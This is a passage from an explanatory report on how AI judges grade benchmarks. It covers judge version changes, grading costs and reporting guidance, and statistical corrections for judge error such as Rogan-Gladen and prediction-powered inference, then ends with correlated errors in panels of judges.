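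The index is an average of many tests, so a change of judge could make a big difference to one test and still move the index only slightly. If a test has a weight of 10%, as HLE-Diamond does in the current version, its score has to change by 10 points to move the index by 1. The same update also changed the tasks and grading of a banking test, so the judges may not be responsible for the whole 2.7 points.

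Artificial Analysis replaced all its published results at once, which keeps the models on its site comparable with one another. But July and September scores quoted in the same article are still different measurements. Such changes are common. Artificial Analysis changed GDPval-AA's Elo scale twice in 2026, first tying it to human work in June and later fixing one DeepSeek model at 1600 instead. A model's rating could rise or fall without any change in its work.

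APEX shows how hard it can be to isolate the effect of a change in judges after the change has been made. When Bencheck and colleagues replaced the judge panel, they also doubled the number of tasks, halved the average number of criteria, and switched from the median of three attempts to the mean of eight. Any of these changes could raise or lower a model's score. The cleanest way to change judges is to keep the candidates' old answers, have both the old and new judges grade them, and publish both sets of scores.

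Keeping the answers also helps when a company withdraws a judge. Scale Labs names the exact version of its judge, o3-mini-2025-01-31, which prevents silent updates, but nobody outside OpenAI can run that version once the company retires it. Artificial Analysis replaced Qwen3, an open-weight judge, with GPT-5.6 Luna. The switch may have improved accuracy but removed the protection that open weights give against a judge being retired.

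### What grading costs

Judges cost much less than human graders, but some are still expensive. Matching short answers takes one brief call per question. PaperBench's judge cost about $66 per paper, or roughly $1,300 for one attempt at all 20 papers, because it had to read whole code projects. An expert would need tens of hours to grade each paper. A run of Majurski and Matuszek's pipeline cost $16, and about half of the computing went into writing the test.

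Dev and colleagues based the thousandfold saving mentioned earlier on what they paid non-expert graders at their institution's rates. At a typical crowdwork website's rates, the saving would be about 400-fold.

Published evaluation costs often leave out the judge. For GDP.pdf, Artificial Analysis reports the cost of running the candidate model, but not the cost of the 6,375 judge calls or of preparing the documents. This is reasonable for readers who want to know what a model would cost them to use, but misleading for anyone budgeting for the evaluation.

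Experts are probably the biggest expense in rubric-based tests. APEX involved 137 of them, and the tasks they wrote would take a professional 2.7 hours on average. With a judge, the evaluator pays for this work once and can then test any number of models. This makes expensive rubrics much more worthwhile than if people also had to do the grading. It also tempts evaluators to keep using a test after its questions leak or become too easy.

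### What others need to repeat a score

NIST's January 2026 notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, presents a draft guide called AI 800-2 for comment. The voluntary guide covers how to choose tests, run them, and report the results. The July 2026 guidance from NAAIMES builds on this draft and gives specific advice about judges.

NAAIMES recommends checking judges against people, and also using the same graders, rubrics and scoring criteria for every model. Evaluators may adapt the candidates' prompts to get each model's best performance, but not the grading. They should keep the judge's logs as well as the candidate's, and record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the code, the prompts and the scoring settings. If they revise a rubric after seeing early answers, they should document what they changed, why, and how it affected the results.

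NAAIMES also says that evaluators should tune their prompts and settings on different questions from the ones they report results on. The same should apply to a judge's prompt. If an evaluator rewrites the prompt until the judge agrees with 100 human verdicts, the judge's agreement with those verdicts no longer shows how well it will grade new answers.

The guidance formally excludes tests of AI agents, although NAAIMES says many of its practices apply to them. It therefore fits HLE and HealthBench better than PaperBench or FrontierCode, where a judge has more to decide and the records are more complicated. NAAIMES also warns that automation can push evaluators toward skills that machines can easily score. HLE, for example, deliberately bans open-ended questions, since its organizers say a high score alone wouldn't show an ability to do research.

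Judge-graded scores reported under the same benchmark name can come from different questions, judges or input formats. "Humanity's Last Exam" could mean the original 2,500 questions, the 2,158 without images, HLE-Diamond, or HLE-Rolling, a version that its organizers keep correcting. The judge could be o3-mini, GPT-4o or GPT-5.6 Luna. Surge AI and Artificial Analysis both use the same 100 GDP.pdf tasks, but Surge AI uses a different judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and gives candidates the original file, while Artificial Analysis gives them extracted text and page images. Artificial Analysis says the two sets of scores aren't comparable.

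A useful report would give the version of the questions, the judge's exact version and settings, its full prompt, and everything else it could see. It would explain how the evaluator combined results from several judges or attempts and handled unreadable verdicts. It would also say how often the judge agreed with people on answers from the same test. Of the evaluations here, HLE and APEX come close to giving the details about the questions and judge setup, since both publish their judge's prompt and settings, but agreement figures are harder to find.

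APEX keeps its 400 tasks private because developers could train on them if they were published. Bencheck and colleagues released 100 similar tasks and their grading software, which let outsiders repeat the method but not check the main scores. GPT-5 scored almost the same on both sets, but GPT-5.1 fell from 59.4% to 48.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 57.3% to 45.4%. An independent group with access to the private tasks could regrade a sample of the stored answers without making anything public.

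## How do a judge's errors change a benchmark score, and can they be corrected?

Even a judge that agrees with people on most answers can give a model a score that is much too high or too low. To work out the size and direction of the error, an evaluator needs the judge's sensitivity, $s$, which is the share of right answers it accepts, and its specificity, $t$, which is the share of wrong answers it rejects.

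### From true accuracy to the observed score

Suppose a model answers a share $p$ of the questions correctly. The judge accepts a share $s$ of those answers. The other $1-p$ of the answers are wrong, and the judge accepts a share $1-t$ of them. The score that the evaluator sees, $q$, is the sum of the two:

$$q = ps + (1-p)(1-t)$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* uses the example of a judge that accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones. With this judge, a model that got everything wrong would score 30%, and a perfect model would score 90%. The two kinds of mistake cancel out only for a model with a true accuracy of 75%. Models below that level score too high and models above it score too low, so the gaps between models look smaller than they are.

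If the evaluator knows $s$ and $t$, some algebra gives the true accuracy. The formula above is the same as $q = p(s+t-1) + (1-t)$, so

$$p = \frac{q + t - 1}{s + t - 1}$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening, where researchers face the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is.

The correction fails when $s + t = 1$. The judge then accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, so its verdicts contain no information about accuracy, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. The correction is also unreliable when $s + t$ is only a little above 1, because the denominator, $s + t - 1$ (known as Youden's $J$), is then small, and dividing by it magnifies every error. An error of one point in the observed score becomes 1.25 points in the corrected score if $s + t$ is 1.8, and 10 points if it is 1.1.

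The formula can also give impossible results. If $s$ and $t$ are both 0.9 and a model scores 8%, its corrected accuracy is −2.5%. This can happen by chance on a short test, but it may also mean that the evaluator measured $s$ and $t$ on answers that are easier or harder for the judge to grade than this model's.

### How a judge can reverse a ranking

A judge usually ranks models correctly if its error rates are similar for all of them, but different error rates can reverse the order. For example, a judge that is lenient with model A and strict with model B can score A higher even when B is better.

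| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 40% | 45% |
| Sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Specificity | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Observed score | 47% | 41% |
| Corrected with the model's own rates | 40% | 45% |
| Corrected with shared rates of 0.90 and 0.90 | 46.25% | 38.75% |

A's observed score is $0.40 \times 0.95 + 0.60 \times 0.15 = 0.47$, and B's is $0.45 \times 0.85 + 0.55 \times 0.05 = 0.41$. B is 5 points more accurate than A but scores 6 points lower. Correcting each score with the judge's rates for that model gives $(0.47 + 0.85 - 1)/0.80 = 0.40$ for A and $(0.41 + 0.95 - 1)/0.80 = 0.45$ for B, which correctly puts B ahead.

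To save on human grading, an evaluator might measure the judge's rates once and use them for both models. In the last row, this increases A's false lead from 6 points to 7.5. A shared correction subtracts the same number from both scores and divides both by the same $J$, so as long as $J$ is positive, it can widen the gap but never narrow it or change which model is ahead.

This has happened with real models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro. Gemma was truly 4.8 points more accurate, but with Mistral Large as the judge, the raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A shared correction widened that gap to 33 points (95% interval 19 to 49). The judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones ($J$ was about 0.09), but it did better with Qwen's (0.38).

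Fiedler recommends checking whether $J$ differs between the models before sharing a correction between them, but warns that a small difference doesn't prove sharing is safe. In the table's example, $J$ is exactly 0.80 for both models, so the check would find nothing wrong. Evaluators therefore need to compare sensitivity and specificity separately.

High agreement doesn't rule out a reversal either. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that when a judge agrees with the truth on a share $r$ of a model's answers, the model's score can still be off by up to $1-r$ in either direction. At 85% agreement, one model's score could be 15 points too high and another's 15 points too low. To guarantee the order of two models that are 2 points apart, agreement would have to be above 99% for both. This is the worst case, and a judge's errors are usually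 more similar across models. But when Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B's answers, 79% of which were right, as the answer key for MMLU, the order of the ten best models changed considerably.

Some of this distortion depends on which judge grades which model. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, also used models' own answers as the key for multiple-choice questions. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underrated more accurate models, consistent with Soboroff's objection. Kim and colleagues conclude that evaluators should measure error rates separately for each combination of judge and model.

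### Why more questions don't help

An ordinary confidence interval measures the uncertainty that comes from sampling the questions. It narrows as the test gets longer but stays centered on the observed score. If the judge's score for model A settles at 47%, the intervals are:

| Number of questions | 95% interval for A's score | Contains the true 40%? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% to 57% | yes |
| 1,000 | 44% to 50% | no |
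| 10,000 | 46% to 48% | no |

The longer test is more misleading because it precisely estimates how often the judge accepts A's answers, not how often A is right. With 10,000 questions for each model, A's false lead over B would have an interval of 4.6 to 7.4 points, and most readers would take the lead as real.

In simulations with 1,000 questions, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* found that 95% intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, except at the few accuracies where the judge's mistakes roughly cancelled out.

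### Correcting the score with a small human sample

To fix the problem, the evaluator needs some answers with trustworthy grades. One method, prediction-powered inference, uses the judge's verdicts on all the answers and people's grades on a random sample of them. The estimate is the judge's average plus the average difference between the human and judge grades on the sample:

$$\hat{p} = \bar{q} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(h_i - j_i)$$

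Here $\bar{q}$ is the judge's average on the large set, and $n$ is the number of answers people graded. $h_i$ is 1 if the person accepted answer $i$ and 0 if not, and $j_i$ is the same for the judge. Suppose the judge grades 10,000 answers from each model in the earlier example, and people grade 400 of each. A typical sample would look like this.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's score on all answers | 47% | 41% |
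| Right answers the judge rejected, out of 400 | 8 | 27 |
| Wrong answers the judge accepted, out of 400 | 36 | 11 |
| Average human grade minus judge's grade | −7 points | +4 points |
| Corrected score | 40% | 45% |
| Margin of error | ±3.3 points | ±3.1 points |
| Margin from the 400 human grades alone | ±4.8 points | ±4.9 points |

The judge's verdicts make the estimates more precise without biasing them. The interval for B's lead is about 0.4 to 9.6 points. Without the judge, it would be about −1.8 to 11.8, which includes zero, so the evaluator couldn't say which model was better. The method also works for rubric scores and ratings, since it needs only averages and differences.

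The estimate is unbiased even if the judge is terrible, but a terrible judge can make it less precise than the human grades alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by adding a weight, $\lambda$:

$$\hat{p} = \bar{h} + \lambda(\bar{q} - \bar{j})$$

The corrected score starts from the average human grade on the sample, $\bar{h}$, and adds a weighted adjustment based on whether the judge scored the whole test higher or lower than the sample. A weight of 1 gives the original method, and 0 ignores the judge. The program chooses the weight that gives the smallest margin of error, so a judge with useless verdicts gets a weight close to 0.

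Both versions require human grades for a random sample of the same model's answers to the same test. If people graded only A's answers to easier questions, where A was right 70% of the time, the judge's score there would be 71% and the correction would be −1 point instead of −7. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) adds that the predictions must be independent of the data used to correct them, so an evaluator can't reuse human grades that were used to tune the judge's prompt.

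Some leaderboards use earlier votes to choose the next pair of models to compare, rather than choosing at random, but most of these methods assume that the choice doesn't depend on the votes. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the approach to such leaderboards.

### Which correction gives the best interval?

The Rogan-Gladen formula also needs human grades, because the evaluator has to estimate $s$ and $t$. An honest interval for the corrected score therefore has to include the uncertainty in those estimates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* builds its interval from this approximate variance:

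$$\frac{1}{(s+t-1)^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{n} + \frac{(1-p)^2\,t(1-t)}{m_0} + \frac{p^2\,s(1-s)}{m_1}\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers that only the judge graded, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of wrong and right answers in the human-graded sample. A longer test shrinks only the first term. In the paper's simulations, the resulting 95% intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time.

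The intervals can still be too wide to be useful. Take the judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, a model that is right half the time, and 200 human grades. Even if the judge grades an unlimited number of answers, the margins of error are as follows.

| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen correction | ±8.9 points |
| Human grades alone | ±6.9 points |
| PPI++ | ±5.5 points |

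With the first method, the Rogan-Gladen correction, the evaluator would do better to ignore the judge and use the human grades alone. The correction uses those grades only to measure the judge's error rates and discards their direct evidence of how often the model is right. For a model with 50% accuracy and a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity, both must be above about 85% before the correction beats human grades alone. The paper tested seven judges on chatbot comparisons involving Alpaca-13B, and none was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker judges. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval.

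Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, with large samples, prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction unless the judge is perfect. For right-or-wrong verdicts, the weighted version of prediction-powered inference is as precise as any method can be under the same assumptions.

They also tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, comparing Claude Opus 4 with each of three rivals. They used about 10% of the votes, or 41 to 49 per pair, to correct the verdicts of GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2. For three of the six judge-rival combinations, the 90% interval around the uncorrected win rate missed the true win rate in all 1,000 random splits of the data. The PPI++ intervals contained the true win rate about as often as they should and averaged 27 to 30 points wide, compared with 76 to 96 points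 for Rogan-Gladen.

However, 41 to 49 human votes alone would give a standard interval only about 23 to 26 points wide. The judges therefore seem to have added nothing, perhaps because the method had to estimate extra quantities from so few votes. For one rival, $J$ was only 0.14 with either judge, so the judges had little information to add.

One advantage of the Rogan-Gladen correction is that it can remain valid when the human sample comes from an easier or harder test. In the example with the easier questions, A's own $s$ and $t$ would still correct 47% to 40%. This works only if the judge's error rates are the same on both tests, and judges are often worse on harder questions. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also builds the judge's error rates into the estimate, but lets them vary between groups of answers.

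Neither correction works well when the judge is very bad. In Fiedler's biology comparison, separate Rogan-Gladen corrections removed the false lead, but the interval ran from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ got the direction right but estimated Gemma's lead at 15 points when the true lead was 5, and its interval excluded the true difference. The PPI++ estimate was almost as far off with the other judge, so the human-graded sample may, by chance, have contained answers that made Gemma look too good.

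Corrections for length need no human grades, but they carry the risk described earlier. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that they help when length is unrelated to quality but can hurt when it isn't. On a set of questions with seven answers each, correcting for length reduced the share of the two best answers that the method found from 0.58 to 0.52. (GPT-4 had ranked those answers, and it may have favored detail itself.)

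Fiedler's advice on reporting is sensible. A report should say whether the scores are raw or corrected, which correction was used, how many human grades it relied on, and whether those grades were collected separately for each model or shared across models. It should give the judge's sensitivity and specificity, each with its own interval, and say which sources of uncertainty the main interval covers. If $J$ is low or differs between models, evaluators should make a weaker claim instead of looking for the method that gives the best result.

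### How many human grades can a judge save?

Dorner and colleagues asked how much human grading a judge can save if the evaluator uses the best possible correction. The answer depends on the correlation, $\rho$, between the judge's verdicts and the true grades. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, each human grade can be worth at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

human grades without the judge. They then prove that $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5, and the saving therefore at most a factor of two, if the judge's agreement with the true grades is at least 50% but no higher than the candidate model's accuracy. In other words, if the judge makes at least as many mistakes in grading as the candidate makes in answering, an evaluator who would otherwise need 1,000 human grades will still need at least 500.

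Suppose a judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9. If the candidate is right half the time, $\rho^2$ is 0.64, and 100 human grades plus the judge give an estimate about as precise as 278 human grades alone. If the candidate is right 90% of the time, the equivalent is only 164 human grades. The judge's error rates are the same in both cases, but the stronger candidate makes so few mistakes that half of the answers the judge rejects are right.

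The limit applies to right-or-wrong grades, unbiased methods and human grades for a random sample of answers. Choosing the sample more cleverly might help a little, and so might using a judge that gives probabilities instead of verdicts. When Llama 3.1 405B gave probabilities, the saving in human grades rose just above a factor of two for Llama 3 70B, which is slightly weaker than the judge, but stayed below two for Claude 3.5, which is stronger.

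The more important exception is a task where grading is much easier than answering. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the candidate, the limit rises from two to four. A judge with a correct reference answer may make far fewer than that, so the limit matters much less for tests like Humanity's Last Exam than for open-ended advice with no reference.

The factor of two is a maximum, and actual savings are often smaller. On MMLU and MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found factors below two in every case except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Savings can be small with newer judges too. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 matched 68% of about 55,000 human preference votes. If the two verdicts are equally common and the judge's errors are symmetrical, that level of agreement gives a factor of only about 1.16.

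### Panels of judges

Another way to reduce errors is to ask several judges and take the majority verdict. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time and make mistakes independently. All three are right in $0.8^3 = 51.2\%$ of cases, and exactly two are right in $3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 38.4\%$, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. With nine such judges, the majority would be right 98% of the time.

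Now suppose every judge is wrong on the same 10% of answers, and on the rest they make independent mistakes that bring each judge's overall accuracy to 80%. The majority of three judges is then right only 86.9% of the time, and adding more judges cannot raise this above 90%. When all three agree, they are wrong about 14% of the time, compared with 1.5% if all their mistakes were independent.

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues looked at 71 models on four-option questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Choosing among the three wrong options at random would give 33%. Some of the excess probably comes from wrong options that would tempt anyone. In a larger set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes,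 but so did accurate models from different companies. The best available judges may therefore be the least independent.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found an even stronger overlap. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

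In both studies, the models answered questions instead of grading answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, studied judging more directly by running a panel of nine models from seven developers on four tests. Three asked about the relationship between short texts, such as whether one sentence follows from another, and used the majority opinion of 100 people as the correct label. The fourth was RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two answers.

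| Test | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Predicted for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Kohli summarizes the overlap as an effective number of judges. If $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar{\phi}$ between their errors, they are worth about

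$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

independent ones. The average correlation on MNLI was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2, and even an unlimited number would be worth only about 2.6. Using one judge per developer didn't help, and asking the judges to reason first made their errors slightly more similar. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and the prediction for independent judges, apart from one unstable method that did better on one test and worse than a simple majority on another.

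Panels can still be useful despite these results. On MNLI, the panel was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than a judge picked at random, who would be right 67.5% of the time on average. An evaluator can find the best single judge only by checking all of them against trusted labels. Kohli notes that an earlier study by Verga and colleagues found that panels of smaller models did better than one large judge. Many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous and people had disagreed about them, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people didn't choose. The correlations between judges' errors could also be different for long, open-ended answers.

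Still, the results support APEX's decision to replace its panel with one judge, if that judge was the best available. Once an evaluator has a few judges, money for more of them is probably better spent on human grades, which can reveal errors that all the judges share. People should grade a random sample, including answers on which the panel agrees. On MNLI, all nine judges gave the same verdict on 319 of 1,000 items, and about 9% of those verdicts were wrong. Human checks of only the items on which the judges disagreed would have missed all of these errors.
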